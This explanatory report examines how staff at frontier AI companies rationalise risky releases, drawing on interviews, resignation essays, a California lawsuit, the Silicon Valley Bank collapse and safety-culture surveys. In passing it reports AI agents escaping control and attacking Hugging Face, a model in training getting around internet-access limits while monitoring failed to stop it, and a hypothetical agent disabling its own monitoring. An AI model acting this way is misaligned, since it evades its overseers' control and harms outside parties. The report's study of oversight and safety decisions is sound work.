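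### Engineers who say they cannot act

Alessia Vlasceanu, a doctoral researcher at the University of Manchester, interviewed AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research organisations. They could readily name problems with their systems, such as inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions, and knew which safeguards they wanted, but felt unable to introduce them (University of Manchester, *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI*, September 2026). They blamed deadlines, commercial pressure, box-ticking compliance and rewards for speed rather than rigour. Vlasceanu said they worked in organisations "where raising concerns costs you professionally".

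Nearly half of Griffin's developers thought they could pause a project, so the two studies seem to disagree. The difference may come from who was interviewed, the four years between the studies, or the questions asked. A developer may be allowed to stop a project in an emergency but regularly lack the time to test it properly. The university did not announce how many engineers took part in the newer study, and the researchers plan a larger survey to check the findings.

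An interview also cannot show whether an engineer who says "I saw the problem but couldn't do anything" is right. The company may ignore its engineers, or the engineer may never have tried to act and be displacing responsibility. These cases are easier to tell apart if the interviewer asks what the engineer did next, whom they told and what answer they got.

Vlasceanu concluded that companies must change working conditions and that "training the individual engineer harder is not going to make the difference." Her interviews support the first claim better than the second. They give reason to doubt that engineers lack awareness, but she did not test whether training helps. Training in how to raise an objection, for example, might still help engineers who already know that something is wrong.

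Developers who don't object to a risky decision are not necessarily rationalising it. Sometimes they hesitate because they see reasonable arguments for opposite courses of action, which is called moral ambivalence. For *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology*, Vaast (2025) held 55 interviews with AI developers about this experience in 2020 and 43 in 2023.

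### What the interviews leave out

Nobody seems to have published a survey or an experiment on how staff at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind make or excuse safety decisions. If these companies survey their employees about safety, they do not appear to have released the results. So there is no figure for how common rationalisation is among the people who decide whether to release a frontier model, and the 70% figure from health care is not an estimate of it.

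The interviews with Nichol's and Griffin's developers also took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Only three of Nichol's 40 participants worked at general software companies. Some of Griffin's participants may have worked at a leading AI company, but only seven worked in technology and the study names no employers, so it provides little evidence about such companies. People who agree to discuss ethics with a researcher are also probably more interested in it than their colleagues. Griffin and her co-authors acknowledged this, and thought that less interested developers would have given a worse picture.

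Nichol's findings on health-care developers are probably a better guide to which excuses staff at frontier AI companies make than to how often they make them. "The clinician decides" resembles "the customer sets the permissions", and any engineer can say that something is not their job. But a health-care developer can picture a particular patient who is wrongly refused treatment, while someone at a frontier company may have to weigh a small chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Many people also join frontier companies because they already worry about such catastrophes. They may be less likely than Nichol's participants to say their own work carries no risk, and more likely to say the risk is worth taking because someone less careful would take it otherwise.

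### What people said when they resigned

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, where he helped draft its frontier safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models. In October 2026 he published an essay in *The Atlantic* called "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to Financial Express' *‘Not nearly careful enough’*, he argued that the company was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care, and that new laws or specific rules alone would not fix this.

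Robinson mainly criticised "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as writing that the company "has thrived by trial and error". Things will sometimes go wrong under this method, and Robinson thought the errors would become more harmful as the models became more capable. He wanted AI companies to plan as slowly and carefully as nuclear plants and busy airports.

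Robinson called incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face "typical of the industry, given the speed and flexibility with which people operate", and did not describe colleagues struggling with their consciences. His account is closer to the normalisation of deviance than to moral disengagement. A team that has launched a dozen models and repaired each one afterwards is used to assuming that the next problem can be repaired too.

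He also discussed a later incident that OpenAI disclosed, in which a model in training got around limits on its internet access. According to Globes, an Israeli business newspaper, the monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model down automatically as it should have. OpenAI had improved its security after the first incident, and the second exposed a different weakness, which supports his point about speed and repair.

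Robinson complained that OpenAI deals with problems once they have appeared. OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It has paused training after incidents, but that is consistent with Robinson's complaint. To answer him, OpenAI would have to give examples of staff slowing a project because of a risk they had foreseen, and say how often managers refused when staff asked for more time.

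Robinson's facts are better supported than his diagnosis. His job is a matter of record, and OpenAI itself had disclosed the two incidents. His claim that the culture caused them is a judgement he made after the damage was done. He had helped write the rules he now considers insufficient, so he knew them in detail but may also have wanted to distance himself from the results. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he thought he should have stayed and fought for change, but that he thought the pace inside the company made this next to impossible.

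Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, had left in February 2026 with a much vaguer public letter. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", but gave no specific reason for leaving, as Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* noted. He also described constantly feeling "pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Tech Brew (2026). Unlike Robinson, he described people who know their values and act against them, which is the behaviour Bandura's theory is meant to explain. But he mentioned no decision that anyone could check, so his letter is evidence that a senior safety researcher felt this conflict but offers little information about how Anthropic makes decisions.

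In the same week, Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, resigned from OpenAI over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing the chatbot's answers, but she expected financial pressure to lead the company to break that promise. Advertising is a smaller matter than the dangers Sharma had in mind, but Hitzig's prediction is more useful as evidence because anyone can check it against what OpenAI does over the next few years.

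People who resign in public are a small and unusual part of the workforce. They are likely to be unhappier than those who stay, and newspapers are more likely to cover dramatic departures than contented employees. Several others left Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2026, but they could read one another's statements, so their complaints are not independent. Hindsight does not explain every complaint, though. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems act in line with human goals), resigned in May 2024, two years before the attack on Hugging Face. He said the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety culture (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

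### Concern among people who stayed

Many current employees of AI companies have also voiced their concerns publicly, in a July 2026 letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter is useful evidence because its signatories, unlike Robinson and Sharma, had to go on working with their managers afterwards. They evidently saw the risks and were not too frightened to say so together.

The letter is weaker evidence about everyday decisions, because signing a general statement alongside many colleagues takes less courage than telling your own manager that a launch should be delayed. Outsiders also cannot tell what the people who didn't sign believe. Some may have disagreed, and others may have worried about their jobs or not read the email.

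Senior people share some of these fears. Robinson cited a warning from Paul Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board, that rapid gains in AI capabilities could soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. If a company's own board member says this, more information about the danger is probably not what its staff need most.

### California's case against OpenAI

The California Attorney General sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November, under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The complaint's opening pages are mostly about decisions that people at OpenAI made before the attack. They allegedly tested models they knew were dangerous, using a flawed environment without proper oversight, after deliberately leaving out or removing the safeguards that released models have. They also allegedly broke the company's internal policies and continued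 experiments despite evidence that OpenAI's security was too weak.

Some of these untested claims, if true, would reveal more about safety culture than others. Removing safeguards for a test can be reasonable, because testers can't measure what a model is capable of if it refuses every dangerous request, but the test environment then has to be much more secure. The alleged breach of internal policies would reveal more, especially if the state could show who knew about the policies and what reasons they gave for ignoring them.

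The charge that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of earlier escapes covers two different failures. Staff may have missed the signs, perhaps because nobody was responsible for checking the logs, in which case the company needs better monitoring. If someone saw the signs and ignored them, an investigator would want to know whether that person felt uneasy or thought the signs were normal.

According to the complaint, OpenAI said it learned that it had lost control of its agents only days after the attack, when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI had assured the public that it kept such tests under strict control and constant oversight. The arrangements its staff relied on didn't work, whatever they believed about the risk.

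The Attorney General's charge that OpenAI's culture caused the attack calls for some caution. A plaintiff has an incentive to describe a series of errors as a culture, because a pattern sounds worse than a mistake. The state also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If so, the state had received hardly any internal messages from OpenAI when it made the charge, although it may have had other sources. The lawsuit could eventually make such messages public, and they would be better evidence than anything now available, but it could also lead staff at every AI company to put less in writing.

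OpenAI's defence that every major lab has identified the same problem has some basis in fact, though people often use this kind of comparison to excuse harm. Anthropic has acknowledged that incorrect settings accidentally disabled some of its protections. Robinson mentioned this incident in his essay, so he and OpenAI agree that the problem extends beyond one company, although he meant it as a criticism. If they are right, replacing a few managers at OpenAI would probably achieve little, because the new ones would come from companies with similar habits.

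## Telling a rationalisation from a sound reason

Staff at AI developers often use one of four arguments to defend going ahead with a model: a less careful rival will build it anyway, safety research needs the most capable models, gradual release lets everyone learn, or the new model adds little to existing risk. Thoughtful people hold each of these views, and each is sometimes right, so colleagues can't dismiss them as nonsense. That also makes them useful to someone who has already decided to launch. A reviewer needs to know what each argument establishes when made properly before asking whether a manager is using it as an excuse.

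### A less careful rival will build it anyway

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's frontier safety framework, contains a careful version of this argument. It argues that if one developer paused to build protections while others continued without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic gave this as its reason for no longer promising to keep its own models' risk acceptable whatever its competitors did. It conceded that the situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

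The argument depends on a prediction about the rival, and some invented numbers show how much. Suppose that releasing a model now carries a 4% chance of serious harm. If the company waits, a rival releases first with probability r, and the rival's model carries a 5% chance of harm. Otherwise the company releases a better-tested model, with a 1% chance. Suppose also that only the first release matters. The chance of harm from waiting, in per cent, is then:

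5r + 1(1 − r) = 1 + 4r

Waiting is safer when its chance of harm is below 4%, that is, when r is below 75%. If r is 80%, waiting carries a 4.2% chance of harm and the argument for releasing now holds, but if r is 50%, the chance is 3% and the argument fails.

Nobody can measure r, and people who want to launch have a motive to believe it is high. A manager who goes from "it's a coin toss" to "they'll almost certainly beat us" has reversed the answer without learning anything about the model. The other figures are guesses too, and changing one moves the break-even point.

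| Change to the example | Waiting is safer if r is below |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| More testing only reduces the risk to 3% | 50% |
| The rival's model carries a 10% risk | 33% |
| The rival's model carries a 4% risk, the same as the company's | 100% |

The argument is therefore strongest when the rival is reckless or when further testing would achieve little. If the rival is just as careful, it is never a reason to release now.

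It also assumes that only the first release matters, which might be true if the winner took the whole market and the rival gave up. But if both companies eventually release and either model can cause harm by itself, launching early doesn't reduce the rival's 5% risk. The total chance of harm is then about 9% if the company launches now and about 6% if it waits, whatever r is.

Waiting might also change what the rival does. The online essay *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate* imagines how the world would react if the company stopped, and its writer thinks it "far from obvious" that worse developers would move ahead. Some people at competing companies seem willing to slow down. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as saying that he expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace until companies share safety standards.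 Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, has called for developers to coordinate a slowdown, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On his view, companies can lower r by agreement, so they shouldn't treat it as fixed.

A defender can answer that hopes are not commitments, and that some rivals are in countries where no American agreement would bind them. Anthropic has responded with conditional commitments, under which it aims to follow stricter recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI worried that others would use the new policy as an excuse to weaken their own, but on balance preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep.

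The Axios headline refers to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what seems best for itself and both end up worse off. If two companies each put r at 80%, both will release early, and each can then cite the other's launch as proof that its estimate was right.

### Safety research needs the most capable models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives several reasons for doing safety research on the most capable models. The most serious problems may only appear in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods only work on large models, and researchers need to see how the methods behave as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will need convincing evidence of the danger, and Anthropic expected that they could only get it by working with large models. The company admitted a difficult trade-off, because research meant to improve safety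 could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

Safety research can justify training and studying a model without justifying its sale. For example, Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and initially used it for safety research instead of releasing it. A manager who cites safety research as a reason to release a model has to explain why the research can't be done without releasing it.

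The usual justification for a risky launch is that the revenue will support safety work. *The Checklist*, an essay from inside Anthropic on what success at AI safety would involve, ties the company's safety work to its access to frontier technology and lists a shortage of computing power among the threats. Computing power is expensive, and customers help to pay for it. The argument is reasonable, but it could justify any profitable launch. A reviewer can ask which research this release will pay for, and whether that research would stop if the launch came two months later.

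A deeper problem is that research on today's models may be falsely reassuring. Anthropic accepted that if AI safety is practically unsolvable, things might look fine until someone builds a very powerful system. Years of good results would then be weak evidence that the next model is safe, and the research programme would have helped to create that model. Anthropic said it should always act as if it might be in this situation unless it had sufficient evidence that it wasn't. If the evidence turned bad, the company would sound the alarm and might put its efforts into halting AI progress. So some evidence would count against continuing, although Anthropic warned that the signs could be sudden and hard to spot.

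### Gradual release lets society and the developer learn

OpenAI is the best-known holder of this view, and David Robinson attacked its practice of iterative deployment when he resigned. The case for the practice is stronger than his criticism might suggest. A few dozen testers can't try everything that millions of users will, so some faults only appear in use, and it is better to find them in a weak model than in a powerful one. Schools, banks and governments also need time to adapt, and several small steps give them more warning than one big jump after years of secrecy.

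Learning by trial and error works only if people notice the errors and can recover from them. If errors do more damage as models improve, as Robinson argued, the method's good record with chatbots is weak evidence that it will work for agents that can break into computers. Gradual release also doesn't prevent harm during testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

Someone who believes in gradual release can partly answer this objection by giving a model to a few hundred customers first and widening access only if nothing serious goes wrong. That works for a model the company runs on its own servers, because the company can withdraw access, but not for one that anyone can download and keep.

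If a company releases models to learn from them, its argument also requires that someone study each model before it launches the next. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that developers might have to pace AI development to give society time to "harden" around new capabilities, Axios reported. A reviewer can ask what the team learned from the previous release and what it changed as a result.

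### The added risk over existing models is small

If a criminal can already get the same help from another company's model, the argument goes, holding this one back protects nobody, so a release should be judged by the difference it makes. Anthropic seems to have reasoned similarly in 2023, when it explained that it had begun to release Claude now that the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models was smaller.

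Small differences between models add up. If each new model increases the number of people able to make a dangerous weapon by 10%, ten releases multiply that number by about 2.6, even though each release looks minor compared with the one before. NASA's engineers made the same kind of comparison when they judged each damaged O-ring by the damage they had already accepted.

A company can prevent this by fixing the point of comparison. Anthropic does so for one of its thresholds, on novel chemical and biological weapons. It asks whether a well-funded team could use the model to do what would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Its example of "otherwise" is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. This keeps the standard from drifting as models improve, but it doesn't show whether withholding a model would still make a difference given what rivals have released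 since. A company therefore also needs to compare the model with those rivals' releases.

The argument also works much better for misuse than for accidents. A criminal who wants help with a weapon needs only one model. But an agent that attacks other people's computers by itself does additional damage, even if many equally unreliable agents are already on sale.

### How Silicon Valley Bank changed its tests

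All four arguments rely on estimates, and people can revise an estimate after seeing a result they don't like. Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and collapsed in March 2023, did something similar with its risk measures. The case is unusually well documented because the Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank, later examined its records.

The bank had invested much of its customers' money in long-term securities, which lose value when interest rates rise. One of its models estimated how far a rise in rates would reduce its economic value of equity, which is the value of what it owned minus what it owed. The bank had breached its own limits for this measure on and off since 2017, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review.

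In April 2022 the bank responded to a breach of a risk limit by changing an assumption in its model. The model now treated deposits as staying in the bank for longer, which made them a better match for the long-term securities and reduced the risk on paper, although the securities and deposits were the same. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, the bank supported the change with a consultant's study and its own analysis, but the evidence was poor. Much of the money had arrived recently, there was little history to go on, and depositors tend to leave sooner when interest rates rise quickly. The measured risk later exceeded the limit again.

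That summer the bank also began to fail a new stress test of whether it could pay its customers if many withdrew money at once. At the end of August the test showed a shortfall of roughly $18 billion over 30 days. In October managers changed two of the test's assumptions, which cut the calculated need by about $8 billion and $5 billion. They also tried to arrange more funding but had not finished by 9 March 2023, when customers withdrew over $40 billion in a day. The authorities closed the bank the next morning.

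The Federal Reserve wrote that the intent behind the October changes was "not clear" from the bank's documents or from interviews with supervisors, and it did not conclude that the managers knew exactly what they were doing. Managers had discussed the deposit assumption with supervisors in January 2022, before adopting it, and supervisors also knew about the October changes. This openness looks more like the normalisation of deviance than deliberate concealment. *Hear no EVE, see no EVE*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, interprets the record as evidence of a lack of concern rather than wilful arrogance.

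Other evidence is less favourable to the bank. Bloomberg Tax found that the bank published its economic-value measure for a decade, then dropped it from its last annual report without explanation. In *Juice the Profits*, the economist Paul Romer, who takes a harsher view of the managers, quotes a Washington Post report based on two anonymous former employees. They said an internal model had produced an earlier warning, after executives began buying longer-term investments in 2020. Kroll and colleagues, who rely on the same reporting, write that the bank's risk department then changed the model's core assumptions. If so, the bank had already adjusted a model in this way before April 2022. But the accounts of former employees are weaker evidence than the documents the Federal Reserve examined.

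### Questions to ask about a convenient reason

A reason that suits the person who gives it can still be true. The bank's customers might have left their money there for years, and a rival may be about to launch. The five questions below can show that a reason deserves a closer look, but they can't prove anyone's motive. A reviewer should also put them to people who want to delay a launch, because they may have self-serving reasons too. A safety team, for example, may enjoy being needed.

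One test is whether anyone wrote the reason down before the result came in. Developers publish thresholds in advance partly to constrain their own later decisions. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, calls the thresholds "forcing functions" because a company that has published a standard will be embarrassed to fall short of it, and so works harder on its protections. Kroll and colleagues add that permission to raise a concern is not enough, and that the organisation has to agree beforehand which concerns will be decisive, or people will argue the matter afresh each time.

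This test is imperfect because people sometimes have good reasons to change a standard late. Anthropic, for example, says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Silicon Valley Bank also changed its stress test late, because supervisors had criticised the old one as too mild, and the new test revealed a problem. A team that changes a standard should therefore report results under both the old and new versions for a while. At the bank, this would have shown readers of the October figures that about $13 billion of the improvement came from changed assumptions.

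*Would the reason justify any release at all?* If every risk in the rival example were ten times higher, releasing now would carry a 40% chance of serious harm, the rival's model 50% and the better-tested model 10%. The break-even point would still be 75%. At r = 80%, the argument would justify launching a model with a 40% chance of serious harm, because waiting would carry a 42% chance. A company that uses this argument therefore needs a separate ceiling, a level of risk at which it will not release whatever its rivals do. An argument without a ceiling isn't necessarily wrong, though, because when every option is terrible, a ceiling could rule out the least terrible one, which is the sensible choice.

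One test of a reason is whether the opposite evidence would have counted against the decision. In July 2022, Silicon Valley Bank's customers were moving money out of accounts that paid no interest, and the bank was replacing it with more expensive funding. Managers told supervisors that this was good because the bank's interest costs now had room to fall if rates dropped. They probably would not have called the opposite trend bad news. Hagendorff argues from psychological research that people usually reach a moral judgement by intuition and find their reasons afterwards, which is how almost any fact can come to support a decision.

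People may not answer this question accurately. Hagendorff also cites evidence that people expect to behave more ethically than they actually do, so an engineer may sincerely but wrongly believe that she would have treated good and bad results alike. It is better to ask her before the test what she would conclude from zero, three or ten failures. Treating good and bad results differently is sometimes justified, because a single run in which an agent disables its own monitoring proves that this can happen, while a hundred clean runs don't rule it out.

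*Who gains if people believe it?* The Federal Reserve found that senior managers' pay at Silicon Valley Bank depended on short-term earnings and shareholder returns and took no account of risk. The managers therefore stood to gain from a model that let them leave profitable investments alone. But at an AI company with employee shareholders, almost everyone may gain from a successful launch, so the question does little to distinguish one person's reasons from another's. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that its work might be biasing its belief in rapid AI progress. The question is more useful for deciding who should make an estimate. Someone with no stake in the launch could estimate r, although an outsider will probably know less about the rival's plans.

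*What would change the decision?* The answer should be something that could realistically happen before the launch. A manager who relies on the rival argument, and accepts the numbers in the example, should say that she would wait if r fell below 75%. If the rival then announces a three-month delay and she still launches on the original date because customers are waiting, her decision probably did not depend on the rival.

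But she may have had two good reasons from the beginning and mentioned only one. Others name a condition they know nobody can meet, such as proof that the model will cause a disaster. A reviewer can reduce both problems by asking at the start for all the reasons and a realistic finding that would defeat each one. If a reason is then defeated, the manager should at least be less confident than before, even if she still wants to launch.

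## Measuring excuses and safety culture

Questioning one manager about one launch reveals little about how common excuses are across a company. To measure that, companies usually start with questionnaires, which are cheap and quick. They can then compare the answers with their own records, and finally let outsiders examine both. The later steps cost more but rely less on what staff are willing to say about themselves.

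### Questionnaires on moral disengagement

Bandura and three colleagues published a questionnaire on moral disengagement for schoolchildren in 1996. It has 32 statements, four for each of the eight mechanisms. Children said whether they agreed with statements such as "It is alright to fight to protect your friends," and those who accepted more of these excuses scored higher.

Bandura advised people who build such scales to write new statements for each area of life, because people need different excuses for different kinds of harm. For example, someone who is strict about lying to friends can be relaxed about pollution. Many researchers who study employees instead use a short general scale that Celia Moore and colleagues published in *Why Employees Do Bad Things* (2012). It has eight statements, one for each mechanism. *Why does a leader's other-oriented perfectionism lead employees to do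 bad things?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) quotes one of them: "Taking personal credit for ideas that were not your own is no big deal." Participants in that study rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

Moore and her colleagues found that people who scored higher on the scale behaved worse according to their supervisors and co-workers as well as their own reports, which is a good reason to take the scale seriously. But none of its statements are about safety, and an engineer who would never steal a colleague's idea might still approve a half-tested model.

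A version about job safety is closer to what an AI company needs. Laura Petitta, Tahira Probst and Claudio Barbaranelli used it in *Safety Culture, Moral Disengagement, and Accident Underreporting* (2017), a survey of about a thousand employees of Italian organisations. Employees who accepted more excuses for unsafe conduct also left more of their accidents unreported. An engineer who files a routine bug report after an AI agent has contacted an outside server makes a similar choice. But the engineer's underreporting mostly endangers strangers, whereas a worker who hides an injury is usually the person who got hurt.

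An AI company could write similar statements about its own work. To give two invented examples, "Skipping a test is fine if earlier models passed it" would cover distorted consequences, and "An engineer isn't to blame for an exception that a director signed" would cover displaced responsibility. Before relying on such statements, the company would have to check that staff understand them the same way and that the scores are related to something staff do.

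### Why the scores are hard to trust

People tend not to admit what they excuse. Most employees can guess which answers their employer would like, and a company that surveys its own staff has to convince them that nobody will trace a bad score back to them. Researchers try to correct for overly favourable answers by asking about ordinary failings. Jiang and colleagues, for example, asked participants whether they sometimes felt resentful when they didn't get their way. Someone who denies every such failing is probably trying to look good, and the researchers can adjust for that. The adjustment probably does little, however, to correct for fear of the employer.

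The scales also measure a general tendency, but a company needs to know about particular decisions. A low average score in the testing team doesn't show whether the team made excuses for last month's launch. A survey can get closer to a particular decision by using an invented case about a worrying test result, with the company's own name in half the copies and a rival's in the other half. This is a survey version of the relabelling check. If 70% of staff would launch their own company's model and 45% would launch the rival's, the gap of 25 percentage points suggests a double standard without anyone having to admit to one. The gap might also have an innocent cause, such as greater trust in the company's own safeguards, so both versions need to describe the safeguards in the same words.

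Another weakness is that the same people usually report both their excuses and their conduct. Jiang and colleagues surveyed 266 employees of Chinese firms twice, four weeks apart. In the first survey, employees rated how perfectionist their boss was and how far they agreed with the eight excuses. In the second, they said whether they would do unethical things for their employer, such as misrepresenting the truth to make it look good. Employees who rated their boss as more perfectionist agreed more with the excuses, and those who agreed more with the excuses were more willing to act unethically for their employer. The link between perfectionist bosses and excuses was weaker among employees who saw being moral as central to who they were.

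That pattern is plausible for an AI company with impossible deadlines. But, like the repeated surveys in Italy, the study can't rule out that something unmeasured caused both the excuses and the conduct. The four-week gap makes it less likely that a passing mood affected both sets of answers, but the same people still gave both. Participants also said what they would do, which may differ from what they did.

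A company can partly avoid this problem by comparing each team's average score with that team's records, such as how often it asked for exceptions to safety rules. The company shouldn't link scores to named individuals, because staff who suspected this would stop answering honestly.

### Whether safety climate surveys predict accidents

Safety climate surveys are easier to answer honestly because the questions are about the workplace instead of the respondent's own morals. In a widely used scale by Dov Zohar and Gil Luria (2005), for instance, respondents say whether top management reacts quickly when told about a hazard.

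Several meta-analyses have examined whether safety climate surveys predict accidents. Sharon Clarke's *The Relationship Between Safety Climate and Safety Performance* (2006) found a correlation of only about −0.2 between climate and accidents, so climate accounted for 4% or 5% of the variation in accidents. Climate was more closely related to whether staff followed safety rules. Its link with accidents was consistent only in studies that measured climate before counting accidents. Michael Christian and three colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *Workplace Safety* (2009). They compared many characteristics of workers and workplaces and found that a work group's shared safety climate had the strongest association with accidents and injuries.

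In *Safety Climate and Injuries* (2010), Jeremy Beus and three colleagues found that injuries predicted an organisation's later safety climate scores better than the scores predicted later injuries. Staff apparently judge safety partly by whether anyone has been hurt recently. An AI company that has never had a serious incident may therefore score well for that reason alone, and a drop in its score after an incident may show only that staff know the incident happened.

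The researchers also found that the most reliable predictor of injuries was how committed staff thought management was to safety, so a company with room for only a few survey questions should ask about that. The link between safety climate and later injuries weakened as they counted injuries over a longer period, which suggests that survey results go out of date.

Nearly all this research counts injuries to workers, such as falls and cuts, which happen often enough to analyse. AI companies worry more about rare events that harm people outside the company, and a workplace can be good at preventing one kind of accident but bad at preventing the other. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, concluded that BP had mistaken its improving injury rates for a sign that its hazardous processes were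 under control. BP could have made the same mistake with a survey that predicted injuries perfectly.

### Snorre Alpha

On 28 November 2004, gas escaped underground during work on a well at Snorre Alpha, an oil and gas platform that Statoil operated in the Norwegian North Sea. The gas came up through the seabed beneath the platform, where a spark could have ignited it. Helicopters took most of the 216 people on board to safety. A few dozen stayed behind and brought the well under control the next day by pumping heavy drilling mud into it. Nobody was hurt, but the Norwegian regulator considered it one of the most serious incidents on the country's continental shelf. The regulator's investigators found serious failures throughout the planning and execution of the well work.

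In a safety culture survey before the blowout, the platform's staff gave favourable answers about how people there dealt with safety. In *Safety Culture Assessment: A Mission Impossible?* (2009), Stian Antonsen compared the survey results with the investigators' very different later account of the culture, which described poor risk assessment and a failure to follow procedures. Antonsen doubted that such surveys can reveal how likely an organisation is to have a major accident.

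The crew may have answered the survey honestly. People who get used to a shortcut stop thinking of it as one, so they can sincerely agree that they follow the procedures, as the normalisation of deviance would predict. This is a more serious problem for a survey than dishonesty, because promising anonymity does not correct it. A survey also records what people value, and the crew may have valued safety highly without knowing that the plan for this well was dangerous.

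The survey may have been more accurate than it looks, though, because the investigators knew that the well had failed and were looking for reasons. If they had visited a year earlier, they might have written a milder report. Platforms that never had a blowout might also have looked bad under the same scrutiny. A single case can't show how often surveys miss serious problems, but this one does show that a company shouldn't use a good survey result as evidence that a risky piece of work is safe.

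A poor survey result is usually more informative than a good one, because employees have many reasons to describe their workplace as safer than it is and fewer to describe it as more dangerous. There are exceptions, since a team in a dispute with its manager may exaggerate the danger. A company that uses a survey mainly to decide where to look more closely is less likely to make the kind of error Antonsen described.

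### What an average can hide

Suppose a company asks 200 staff whether they would report a safety problem. Eight say they would not, so the company announces that 96% would. But all eight work in the same team of 16, which means half of that team would keep quiet.

If the eight had been spread across teams at random, a team of 16 would have contained 0.64 of them on average. Eight in one team is very unlikely to be a coincidence, and the most likely explanation is something about the team, such as a manager who punishes bad news. If this team tests models before release, the 96% figure is misleading as well as incomplete, because the people who won't report problems are the ones whose reports matter most.

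A company should look at survey results team by team before looking at the average. Survey firms often withhold results for very small groups so that managers can't guess who wrote what. This rule is sensible, but it would hide the results of a team of four testers. The company can instead have an outsider interview such a team, or combine the team's answers from several surveys.

People who don't answer can also skew the result. If the company had invited 250 people, 50 had ignored the survey, and half of those 50 would also keep quiet about a problem, the true figure would be 33 out of 250, or 13% instead of 4%. A team with an unusually low response rate deserves a visit even if all its answers were favourable.

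It also helps to ask what people have done, because a hypothetical question such as "Would you report a problem?" invites them to say how they hope they would act. A survey could instead ask, "In the past three months, did you decide not to raise a safety concern?" and follow up by asking why. The answers can show whether people were afraid, too busy or convinced that nobody would act.

### What the company's records add

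Unlike surveys, which collect opinions, records show what people did, provided someone wrote it down. An AI company already has much of the information it needs in its approval forms, test plans and computer logs. Four kinds of record are directly relevant to the decisions where staff tend to make excuses.

| Record | What to count | How the figure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions to safety rules | The share of requests granted, and how often each exception is renewed | Few requests may mean that staff ignore the rule without asking. |
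| Shortened tests | Planned hours of testing minus actual hours | Teams may learn to plan shorter tests. |
| Time to escalation | Hours from the first sign in the logs until someone who can stop the work hears of it | The delay looks short if the clock starts only when somebody files a report. |
| Near misses | Reports from each team, by severity | A rise may mean more danger or more honesty. |

The number of times managers renew an exception is often more informative than the number of exceptions they grant. An exception that keeps a test cluster online for one more week may be reasonable. If managers have renewed it nine times, the company has in effect changed the rule without deciding to, much as NASA did when it waived the same launch constraint for flight after flight.

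When measuring how quickly staff warnings are escalated, the slowest cases matter more than the average. If nine warnings reached a senior person within an hour and the tenth took eight days, the average is about 20 hours, which describes none of them. An investigator would learn most by finding out what delayed the tenth.

Any of these figures can become useless once managers' bonuses depend on it. A manager with a target for fewer reported incidents can meet it by preventing incidents or by discouraging reports, and discouraging reports is easier. The company can reduce the temptation by using the figures to decide where to investigate and keeping them out of performance reviews.

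### Estimating how much goes unreported

Near-miss reports are the hardest of these records to interpret. If a company received 10 reports last year and 30 this year, incidents may have tripled, staff may have become three times as likely to report them, or both may have risen by less. The count alone doesn't show which, so a company may conclude that its culture has become more open when its models are in fact becoming harder to control. Aviation authorities that collect such reports face the same difficulty on a much larger scale.

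An independent audit can help. Suppose auditors search this year's computer logs and find 40 incidents, and then discover that staff had reported 12 of them. The reporting rate is 12 divided by 40, or 30%. If the 30 reports that the company received represent 30% of all incidents, there were about 100 incidents in total. The general formula, which ecologists use to estimate the size of animal populations, is:

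total incidents ≈ (reports received × incidents found by auditors) ÷ incidents on both lists

Here that gives 30 × 40 ÷ 12 = 100. Suppose staff make 60 reports the following year, and a repeat audit again finds 40 incidents, of which staff had reported 24. The reporting rate has risen to 60%, but the estimated total is still 60 × 40 ÷ 24 = 100. Reports doubled because staff reported a larger share of incidents. The earlier rise from 10 to 30 reports remains unexplained because nobody did an audit in the first year. A company that plans to encourage reporting should therefore do its first audit before it starts.

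The method assumes that auditors are equally likely to find an incident whether or not staff reported it. In practice, staff and auditors both tend to notice the obvious incidents, which makes the reporting rate look too high and the total number of incidents too low. Auditors can reduce this bias by searching the logs before they see the reports. They will still miss incidents that left no trace, such as an engineer's decision not to look at a suspicious result.

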